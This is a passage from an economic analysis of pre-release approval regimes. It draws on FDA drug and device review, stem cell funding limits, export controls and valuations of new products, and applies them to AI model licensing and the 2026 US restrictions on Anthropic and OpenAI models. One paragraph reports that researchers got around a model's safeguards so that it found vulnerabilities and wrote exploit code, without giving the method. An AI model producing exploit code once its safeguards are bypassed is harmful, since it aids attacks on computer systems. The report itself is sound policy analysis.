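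A single standard can be far too strict for some patients and too lenient for others. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage, the best threshold was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the standard. An earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best threshold at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

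### Being first with a new device

The FDA also approves medical devices such as pacemakers. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the devices that followed it. This implies review times of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones. The extra wait adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the first device to market.

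Reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. This suggests that pioneers were waiting for the agency to decide what to test.

According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, the delay uses up 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. Smaller companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they could not afford the wait. A pioneer's competitors benefit from the work it does to educate the regulator, whereas the usual problem is that incumbents gain from regulation.

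### Devices moved to a lighter class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to a survey of mostly young companies, getting a device through approval costs an average of $75 million if it is high-risk (Class III) and $24 million if it is moderate-risk (Class II). The maker of a Class II device generally has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a low-risk (Class I) device usually just registers its factory.

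Sometimes the FDA moves a whole type of device to a lighter class, often after years of delay and at a time that companies find hard to predict. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves as a natural experiment. He compared the reclassified types with similar types that stayed in the same class:

| Change relative to similar devices | High-risk to moderate-risk class | Moderate-risk to low-risk class |
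|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, not statistically significant in the main comparison |
| New firms | 600% more | 72% more |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | Possible rise | 61–71% lower |

The 600% increase started from a low base. A typical device type attracted one new firm per decade before the change and about seven per decade afterwards. The result comes from only 12 device types, but it is good evidence that approval costs had been keeping firms out, particularly inexperienced ones. Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions of new devices by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

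Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the surprising fall in injuries after devices moved to the low-risk class. In the 1990s, makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost this defence when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Safety improved mainly at large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than small firms that can go bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had already lost this defence, and safety did not change.

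*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) makes a related argument about drugs. It argues that where a regulator already enforces a strict standard, lawsuits raise prices without improving safety. Both studies suggest that liability can partly substitute for approval, at least when companies can afford to pay for the harm they cause.

Rogers also found that lighter review was safer for older types of device. On average, moving a type from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class raised the share of reported problems that involved serious injury if the type was less than about 30 years old, and lowered it if the type was older. For moves to the low-risk class, the break-even age was 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. But the pattern makes sense, because doctors and engineers have had longer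 to learn how older devices fail.

The FDA chose to reclassify device types that it already considered relatively safe, so the results do not show that it should review every device less strictly. Strict review may be justified for newer and riskier devices. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied stents, the small tubes that hold blocked arteries open. According to their summary for LSE, American approval required a large randomised trial, while European approval often needed only laboratory tests or a small trial. They concluded that the American requirements were about right and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

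### An FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval for any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The proposal is based mainly on aircraft certification, but its steps resemble those of drug approval. A developer would need permission before training. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on what the model had to demonstrate and which experiments to use. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and for monitoring afterwards.

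The proposal acknowledges that no one yet has a complete list of what a safe model must demonstrate, or reliable experiments to demonstrate it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell add that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and that the risks may spread from one system to others.

A drug trial tests something narrow, such as whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults. An AI model has no single result to measure, because the same model can draft a contract, diagnose a rash and attack a computer network. The FDA knows that its standard trial passes 2.5% of useless drugs, but an AI regulator would not know how often its tests passed dangerous models. To balance the two errors and decide how strict to be by Isakov and colleagues' method, it would have to guess most of the numbers.

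A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, and someone dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a high risk for a small chance of a cure. But most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or engineered pandemic would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. This makes the case for review before release stronger for dangerous AI models than for drugs. The case is stronger still when a model's weights are published, because the developer can't withdraw them as Merck withdrew Vioxx after five years.

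Delay harms AI developers far more than drug companies, because a model's useful life is much shorter than a drug's. The FDA aims to review a drug in six to ten months, but GPT-5.2 came out only 127 days after GPT-5. Governments can compensate drug companies for the wait by extending their patents. Europe does not do this for devices, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites a 2026 model in which a three-year extension would raise spending on the riskiest devices for the European market by about 13%. Patent extensions would do little for a frontier AI developer, because its rivals overtake its models with better ones instead of copying them.

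Licensing delays would probably hurt pioneers most, because the first model with a new capability would have to wait while the regulator worked out how to test it. A competitor with a similar model could then be approved faster. Publishing the tests early would help, as it did for devices, but a regulator can't easily write a test for an ability that nobody has seen. During the delay, some users would turn to unlicensed models, much as patients try unapproved treatments while they wait for better ones.

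User fees are easier to copy. An AI regulator could charge developers enough to hire more examiners and commit to deadlines. But hundreds of companies pay the FDA, while an AI regulator might depend on about five. If one of them moved abroad or stopped applying, the regulator would have to cut staff, so it would have a reason to keep its applicants happy.

The device evidence also supports moving AI models to a class with lighter review once people understand how they fail. This would help small developers, which usually work some way behind the frontier. The evidence gives less support for lighter review of frontier models, because they are by definition new, and lighter review seemed to increase serious injuries from new types of device. Lawsuits could not easily replace review at the frontier either, since the worst disasters would cost more than any developer could pay.

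## Research and firms that moved abroad after domestic restrictions

When FDA reviews slowed after 1962, American drug companies began launching many new drugs in Britain first, but stayed in the United States themselves. Warnings that a licence would drive AI abroad often treat several different events as one: scientists taking jobs in another country, a company moving its headquarters, a company staying where it is but starting its next project elsewhere, and foreign rivals taking customers from the firms the rule covers without anyone moving.

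The losses also depend on what moves. When researchers leave, as Calder's team did, their home country bears most of the loss. Moving a headquarters may change little except where the company pays tax. If customers switch to a worse foreign product, the foreign firm gains part of what the home firms lose, and the customers bear the difference in quality.

### Stem cell research after 2001

Scientists obtain human embryonic stem cells by destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. Privately funded research remained legal. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how much American research fell behind as a result.

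The study took 16 important stem cell papers and counted the later papers that cited them, on the reasoning that almost anyone who continued the work would cite at least one. For comparison, it used papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and the policy did not affect RNA interference. The method is difference-in-differences, as in the GDPR studies. The study estimates what would have happened to stem cell papers without the policy from the change in American RNA interference papers relative to foreign ones.

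American stem cell research was 51% below the predicted level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–03 and 29% below it in 2004–07. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Stem cell researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could find non-federal money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years and kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. Foreign partners also helped, since papers that Americans wrote with them fell behind only in 2001.

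Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so the August policy could not have caused the decline in 2001. They point to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. Scientists would still have had to react very quickly for this to explain the decline.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, looked at a longer period and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the field's 1,847 papers between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the five years after the field began in 1998, and even a deep fall in those years would barely change the total for the decade.

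Countries that restricted the research itself did worse than the United States, which restricted funding for it. Ten of them, including Germany, Italy and Japan, contributed 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Some of this gap may reflect public disapproval rather than law, but donors can make up for lost grants more easily than for a legal ban. Refusing an AI licence would be more like a ban than a funding limit, so the American recovery is probably too optimistic a guide to the effects of licensing.

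### Whether the scientists left

A 2006 survey by Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, found that American stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical scientists to have had a recent job offer, especially from abroad, according to excerpts in the California Stem Cell Report (2006). But Capitol Weekly reported that a third of the domestic offers came from California, where voters had approved about $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. The California offers seem to have kept many scientists in the country.

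In *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, Verginer and Riccaboni (2021) used the addresses on scientists' publications to trace their moves from 1998 to 2008. Major changes in the law had a minor but noticeable effect on where scientists moved, while research shifted to supportive states. Research projects seem to have moved more readily than scientists.

Some projects started abroad because Americans had held back. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as their chance to enter the field. American scientists also favored partners in permissive countries, working with them 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other fields.

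### How a comparison can count a move twice

When researchers compare two countries, a project that moves from one to the other counts twice, as with venture deals under the GDPR, because one country's output falls and the other's rises. Ten projects that move widen the gap by 20, while ten that disappear widen it by ten, even though only the projects that disappear reduce the world's total output.

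Comparing countries can show that a rule changed where work happens, and roughly when. It can't distinguish work that moved abroad from work that was never done, unless researchers also follow individual people and projects or compare the world total with a credible forecast. National market shares have the same limitation, and they also fall when foreign firms improve for reasons unrelated to the rule.

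### Encryption and satellites

In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. For much of the decade, companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which a computer could break by trying about a trillion combinations. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and a weaker version abroad. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, stayed in the United States but set up an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to develop strong encryption. That year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Many of these would have existed anyway, so the count doesn't measure the controls' effect. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

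The United States tightened export rules for satellites shortly before it loosened them for encryption. In March 1999, commercial communications satellites moved from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). American manufacturers then lost a large part of the world market, but estimates of how much vary widely. CSIS cites a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, and The Space Review cites a fall from 83% to 50%. For 2000 alone, the reported American share was 38% of contracts in the first seven months (Satellite Today, 2000), 45% of the market (Los Angeles Times, *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*) or 61% (Satellite Today, *ITAR*, 2008).

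The Space Review accepts that export rules can't explain the whole decline. The clearest sign that they mattered is that no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to American controls after the change, and they bought European ones instead. Foreign manufacturers also learned to make parts they had once bought from Americans, such as star trackers, which measure a satellite's orientation. Those customers may never come back, even if the rule is repealed.

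Breaking Defense reports that an industry association estimated American satellite makers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. That figure depends on a guess about how many satellites they would otherwise have sold. In 2011, State and Defense department officials concluded that commercial communications satellites could conditionally leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Satellite Today (2011). If they were right, keeping the satellites on the list by then provided little security for its cost.

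### New York's licence for cryptocurrency firms

In June 2015, New York introduced the BitLicense, which companies need to do virtual currency business in the state or with its residents (Baker McKenzie, 2018). By the August deadline for existing businesses, 22 firms had applied and several others had stopped operating in New York (FinTech Futures, *NYDFS*, 2015). Those that left complained that the application was onerous and compliance was expensive. Gemini, a planned exchange, stayed. Its founders, the Winklevoss twins, already had money and were in no hurry to open (Fortune, 2015).

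By the following year, New York had issued two licences. Of the other applicants, 15 were still waiting, four had withdrawn and four had been refused, according to FinTech Futures' *N.Y. Facing BitLicense Backlog after Lawsky Departure*. Some observers blamed the backlog on the departure of the officials who had written the rules. By comparison, Washington State, with well under half New York's population, had licensed seven virtual currency companies since 2013 under its older money transfer law (Fortune, 2016).

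One early applicant, MonetaGo, withdrew in April 2018 after realising that the licence did not apply to its business. The withdrawal alone took eight months. By then, the regulator would no longer tell Fortune (2018) whether applications were rising or falling, so it is hard to count all the firms that gave up.

In most of the reported exits, firms stopped serving New Yorkers but could keep their staff and their other American customers. New York has only about 6% of the country's population, so for a start-up, losing those customers could cost less than applying for a license.

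### Foreign companies that left American exchanges

Foreign companies also left American stock exchanges after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and critics took this as proof that the Act had driven them out. Leaving was difficult for the first few years because a foreign company generally had to keep filing reports with the SEC unless it had fewer than 300 American shareholders. In 2007, the SEC let companies stop filing if American trading made up no more than 5% of their worldwide volume, and many left that year. The timing suggests that some had long wanted to leave, but it doesn't show why.

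The economists Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz found that the foreign companies that left American stock markets after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act mostly no longer needed outside money to grow. An American listing helps a company raise capital, so it is worth less to one that has stopped expanding. When the SEC made it easier to leave, share prices reacted worse at companies whose managers were more likely to neglect shareholders than at those for which the Act was most expensive. Compliance costs may have been the deciding factor for some companies, but the number of exits is not a measure of what the Act cost.

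### Threats to leave, and an invitation

In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's proposed AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). Two days later, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still serves Europe. The threat may have been a bargaining move, or Altman's meetings that week may have convinced him that OpenAI could comply.

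Meta carried out a narrower threat in July 2024, when it said it would not offer its new models that handle both images and text in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Like the firms that turned New Yorkers away, Meta gave up some customers for one product without having to relocate.

In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that he offered legal certainty, market access and capital, and admitted that people would doubt it could be done. Within days, the US government was reopening access, and Knudsen (2026) questioned how realistic the idea was in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*. Anthropic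 has remained in the United States.

### What holds a frontier developer in place

A trained model is much easier to move abroad than everything its developer needs to train the next one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it in under half an hour.

Data centres need land and electricity and take years to build. A developer could rent computing power abroad, but only where someone has already built enough of it. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that Europe's legal stability can make up for its shortage of computing power. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, so a developer that left to avoid an American AI licence might still need an American export licence to equip its new data centre.

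Staff can refuse to move abroad with a developer. If a company in San Francisco moved to Vienna, its rivals in San Francisco would hire the researchers who stayed behind. Capital moves abroad more easily than staff, but investors who have put billions into an American company may not welcome a move that its government opposes. Customers give a developer little reason to stay, since most buy access over the internet, although a defence ministry may insist on a domestic supplier.

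A start-up with 20 employees and rented computers can move much more easily than a company already training frontier models. Relocation is therefore more likely when founders choose where to start a company, or when established developers choose where to put a new laboratory, than when a company would have to move existing operations. It would also be harder to notice, because no company would announce that it was leaving.

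### Whether restrictions hand sales to Chinese rivals

Critics of the June 2026 restrictions argued that they would send foreign customers to Chinese developers. The satellite case makes this plausible, since foreign buyers did turn to suppliers outside American control. But the order covered only two models, both from Anthropic. A customer in Berlin who lost access could use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI or Google, and would choose a Chinese model only if they preferred it to all of these.

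The restrictions ended too soon for American developers to lose many sales in this way, but the damage to trust may have been greater. A customer who has lost a service overnight has a reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Pröll's letter suggests that European officials were already thinking about their dependence on American suppliers. If they respond as satellite makers did, by building their own alternatives, American developers could lose customers years after the restrictions ended.

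In September, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). The warning is about who will have the best models. A rule that slowed training in the United States would affect that directly, even if American developers lost no customers. Lost sales would affect it only indirectly, by leaving those developers less money to train their next models.

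### Licences for selling and licences for training

The risk of relocation depends heavily on what the licence covers. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical developer with revenue of $4 billion a year, earns half of it at home. Approval costs it $300 million a year, including sales lost during the wait, and moving its training abroad would cost $200 million a year. If the licence applies to training in the home country, Calder saves $100 million a year by moving and can still sell at home. If it applies to selling in the home country, moving saves nothing, because Calder would still need approval unless it gave up $2 billion a year in home revenue.

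A licence to sell also applies equally to foreign competitors. A Chinese company would need approval to sell to the same customers, and an American company could sell abroad without waiting for approval. The June order, like the satellite rules before it, instead restricted what Americans could sell to foreigners and did not restrict their foreign rivals.

However, firms will accept restrictions only if the home market is worth keeping. Few frontier developers could give up the United States market the way start-ups could give up New York. Still, Meta withheld one product from the EU despite the size of that market.

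Licensing only the sale of AI models would not cover their theft or their internal use before release, and it would do little about open-weight models on foreign websites. A government that wants to control those risks also has to regulate training, which gives developers a reason to move training abroad.

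## How economists value products that never appeared

When satellite buyers switched from American manufacturers to European ones, the lost American sales showed up in European accounts, but a product that nobody makes leaves no sales records. A regulator that considers only recorded harm will therefore be too cautious. Critics can also claim that a lost product was worth $1 billion or $100 billion, because there are no sales figures to check the claim against.

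### Why a missing product costs more than a dearer one

Suppose 100 people value a new service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. The service costs $20 per person to supply and sells for $20, so 80 people subscribe. They value it at an average of $40 more than they pay, for a total surplus of $3,200. A $10 tax then raises the price to $30, and ten people cancel. They had been gaining an average of $5 each, so society loses $50. The other 70 pay $700 in tax, but this isn't a loss to society because the government can spend it. On a graph of demand, the $50 is a small triangle, while the $3,200 is the whole area between the demand curve and the $20 price. If a rule keeps the service off the market, society loses the whole area, 64 times the loss from the tax.

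Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, argued that economists had underestimated the harm of tariffs by looking only at the small triangle. In his model of a developing country that imports its equipment, a 10% tariff costs 1% of national income if the same goods stay on sale. But a foreign supplier has to pay a fixed cost to enter the country, for example to set up a repair network, and some suppliers who expect the tariff will stay away. The loss is then 19.8%. For a tariff rate τ, the two losses are

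τ² and 2τ − 2τ³ + τ⁴

Romer acknowledged that his assumptions make demand too sensitive to price, which exaggerates both losses. He presented the calculation as an example and wrote that only evidence could show how large such losses are in practice.

A licence is also a fixed cost, and even a small fixed cost can stop a valuable product. A developer has to recover its development costs, so it will charge more than $20 if it can. With the same 100 people, its most profitable price is $60. Forty people subscribe, the developer makes $1,600 after the cost of supply, and the subscribers gain $800. If development costs the equivalent of $1,500 a month, the developer keeps $100. If it must also pay $200 for a licence, it would lose $100, so the service never appears. Society loses $900, including the subscribers' $800, which the developer did not count when making its decision. Romer traces this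 reasoning to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who in 1844 was working out which bridges were worth building.

### Voicemail and mobile phones

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates what Americans lost when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) delayed two new services. In 1981, AT&T asked to offer voicemail through its local telephone exchanges. The FCC refused, partly because AT&T might have subsidised the service from ordinary phone bills, and the court settlement that broke up AT&T then barred its local successors from offering voicemail. They introduced it in 1990, and about 16 million customers had it by 1996. Mobile phones were technically ready in the early 1970s but did not go on sale in the United States until 1983, because the FCC could not decide who should provide the service. Scandinavia and Japan already had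 it, using equipment invented at AT&T's laboratories.

Hausman's method relies on the "virtual price", at which nobody would buy the product ($100 in the example above). For customers, a ban has the same effect as a price that high. Nobody can observe sales at that price, so he measured how demand varied with actual prices and extended the curve upwards. For mobile phones, he used data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas, where a typical monthly bill ranged from $55 in Buffalo to $125 in New York. A price 1% higher meant about 0.5% fewer subscribers.

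If the demand curve is a straight line, consumer surplus is

spending / (2 × e)

where e is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%. Americans spent about $24 billion a year on mobile service, and e was 0.51, so the surplus was also about $24 billion a year. Hausman considered this a low estimate. He preferred a curve on which every 1% price rise loses the same percentage of customers, however high the price already is. For mobile phones, the area under that curve is infinite, so he measured it only as far as the conditions of 1985, when his industry data began. This gave $50 billion a year, with a standard error of $23 billion. For voicemail, his main estimate was $1.27 billion a year, within a range of $0.5 billion to $2.1 billion. He put the total cost of the mobile phone delay at close to $100 billion.

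In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that these results depend on prices at which nobody had observed any sales. He also criticised the model for leaving out substitutes such as answering machines and car phones. But he accepted the low estimates, because he found it hard to imagine that the keenest business user valued a mobile phone at less than $100 a month.

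Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, questioned Hausman's assumptions about what would have happened without the delay. Hausman assumed that if mobile service had started ten years earlier, it would have cost 50% more in 1983 than it did in 1994. But a handset that cost $250 in 1991 had cost $2,600 in 1983. Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's mid-1970s plans would have created a monopoly, whereas by 1983 it had decided to license two competing companies in each area. The estimate of what mobile phones were worth in the 1990s holds up fairly well against these objections, but the $100 billion figure does not, because few people could have afforded the phones in the 1970s.

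### Cancer research that companies never began

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, inferred missing research from the length of clinical trials. Companies usually patent a drug before they test it, so a long trial uses up much of the patent's 20 years. Cancer trials generally have to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients already survive for years. A company funded a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the National Cancer Institute, a public body, funded an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

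Between 1973 and 2011, nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Only about 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. This might be only because scientists have fewer promising ideas for early cancers.

Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers, for which the FDA accepts quicker evidence, such as blood cell counts, instead of survival. Among these cancers, longer survival did not mean fewer trials. When survival was short and the quicker evidence saved little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers, which suggests that they are not simply easier to study.

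When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were about 13% fewer privately funded trials, compared with about 9% fewer publicly funded ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either quicker evidence or publicly funded trials.

To value the missing research, Budish and colleagues compared how much survival had improved since 1973 for blood cancers and for other cancers. If other cancers had improved as much as blood cancers, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each. Allowing for error, the range is $7 billion to $172 billion, and they call the estimate "rough at best".

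The $89 billion does not measure the harm done by drug regulation. For many cancers, no known quick test reliably predicts survival, so a shorter trial would reveal less about whether the drug works. But the study is good evidence that slow tests change what companies choose to research. An AI regulator that needed a year to test one kind of model and a week to test another would push developers towards the second kind, even if the first was more useful.

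### Where each method goes wrong

| Method | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting missing products | New apps after the GDPR | Counts poor products as good ones |
| Modelling demand | Mobile phones | Ignores substitutes |
| Comparing launch dates between countries | The drug lag | Treats postponed products as lost |
| Tracking investors | Venture deals after the GDPR | Counts the same loss twice |
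| Asking experts | AT&T's forecast of mobile phone use | Underrates unfamiliar products |

Counting missing products is easy, but the count is a poor measure of their value. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, found that a telephone company created services three times as fast after the state relaxed its rules. The study predicted that the company would have introduced 12 times as many services if the lighter rules had always applied. But a company probably launches its best ideas first, so the total value of its services would have increased by much less than their number.

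Comparing launch dates avoids some of this uncertainty, because the product exists and people can judge it. But the comparison overstates the loss if it counts the product's whole value rather than the value missed during the delay. If a drug worth $100 million a year to patients would be used for 30 years but arrives two years late, patients lose $200 million, not $3 billion. The distinction matters less for AI models, because a delay can last as long as a model's useful life.

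Double counting usually happens when someone adds up the results of several methods. Suppose a delay costs a company $40 million in profit. Investors expect the loss, so the total value of the company's shares falls by $40 million. An estimate that includes both figures counts one loss twice. It is safer to use the second figure as a check on the first.

Expert judgement is sometimes the only way to estimate a product's value before it exists, but it can be very wrong. In the early 1980s, AT&T predicted about one million American mobile phone subscribers by 1999. According to Hausman, there were 42 million by the end of 1996. A regulator that relied on AT&T's forecast would have seen little harm in delaying mobile phone service.

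### What generative AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for one amount of money, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying this by 12 months and 115 million users gives an annual consumer surplus of $172 billion. An update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual figure at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

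A minority of users account for most of this value. The median in March was about $11 a month, while 12% of people refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped everyone's value at $500, so the total may be too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real ones. The figure also leaves out AI companies' profits and wider effects, such as faster scientific discovery or new harms.

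### Why a late model costs much less than AI as a whole

At $183 billion a year, generative AI is worth about $15 billion a month to American users. It would be easy to conclude that a licence which holds up a new model for a month costs them $15 billion. But they still have every model already on the market. What they lose is

users × months of delay × (value of the new model − value of the best one available)

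with both values measured after subtracting the price. Suppose 20 million people would switch to a new model worth $110 a month to each of them, and the best existing model is worth $105. A one-month delay costs them $100 million. Using the new model's full value would give $2.2 billion, 22 times too much.

The $5 gap in this example is invented, and there is little evidence on the real size of the gap. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models the harm done by differences in the quality of AI services, notes that nobody has yet tested how these differences translate into losses for users. The gap between competing models may often be small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one.

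A delay costs users more when it applies to every developer, because rivals' new models are late too. The growth in consumer surplus, which was $67 billion in the year to July 2026, gives a rough estimate of the loss. If better models had caused all of that growth, keeping every model one month behind would cost American users about a twelfth of it, or $5.6 billion a year. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the growth came from people who would have started using AI anyway. The average value per user even fell slightly between March and July 2026.

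Some models have no close substitute. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where apps buy access to AI models, and found that some new models mainly took demand from rivals while others mainly attracted new users. A model that mainly attracts new users is closer to Romer's missing product, and the loss from delaying it could be most of what it is worth. A regulator would struggle to tell in advance which kind of model it was delaying. In a small survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran in December 2024, the median user would have accepted 52 cents to give up all AI tools for a month. Fifteen months later, the median was about 22 times as high.

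## What AI release controls have done so far

In June 2026, the US government kept two companies' newest models from most of their customers for two to three weeks. Congress had passed no licensing law, so officials relied on export controls in one case and a request in the other. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023. Several AI products have reached the European Union months late.

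### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

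Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to these partners, not to the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long a model may stay with partners alone, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump feared it would stifle innovation. Shortening the period cut the possible loss of useful life from 71% to 24% for a model as short-lived as GPT-5.

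### Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons.

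The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had induced the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from using this particular technique. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

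Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. It also added a filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The commitments and the extra blocking continued after Fable 5 came back, so the 19-day absence was only part of the burden on Anthropic and its users.

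Most customers lost only the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the next best model. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software might also need controls to keep foreign employees and contractors from using such a model, even indirectly through an automated system. A large bank probably has a compliance department that can set up these controls, but a ten-person start-up may find it easier to choose another model.

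### The customers approved for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

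The general release came on 9 July, 13 days late. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5's life implies that OpenAI earned about $200 million every 13 days in late 2025, after paying for the computing that served its users. The delay probably cost much less than that, because OpenAI kept selling its older models. Some of the time was also useful. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that people were to spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the general launch.

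The approved customers benefited most clearly, because they could use a model their competitors could not yet buy. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making such an approval process the default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

The two developers' delays largely offset each other. Without them, Fable 5 would have been on general sale for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived. Instead it was on sale for 11 days, three before the export controls and eight after. Anthropic therefore lost six days of its lead, although Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. Users lost time with both models. This fits the prediction that when all the leading developers have to wait, the public loses more than the change in the companies' relative positions suggests.

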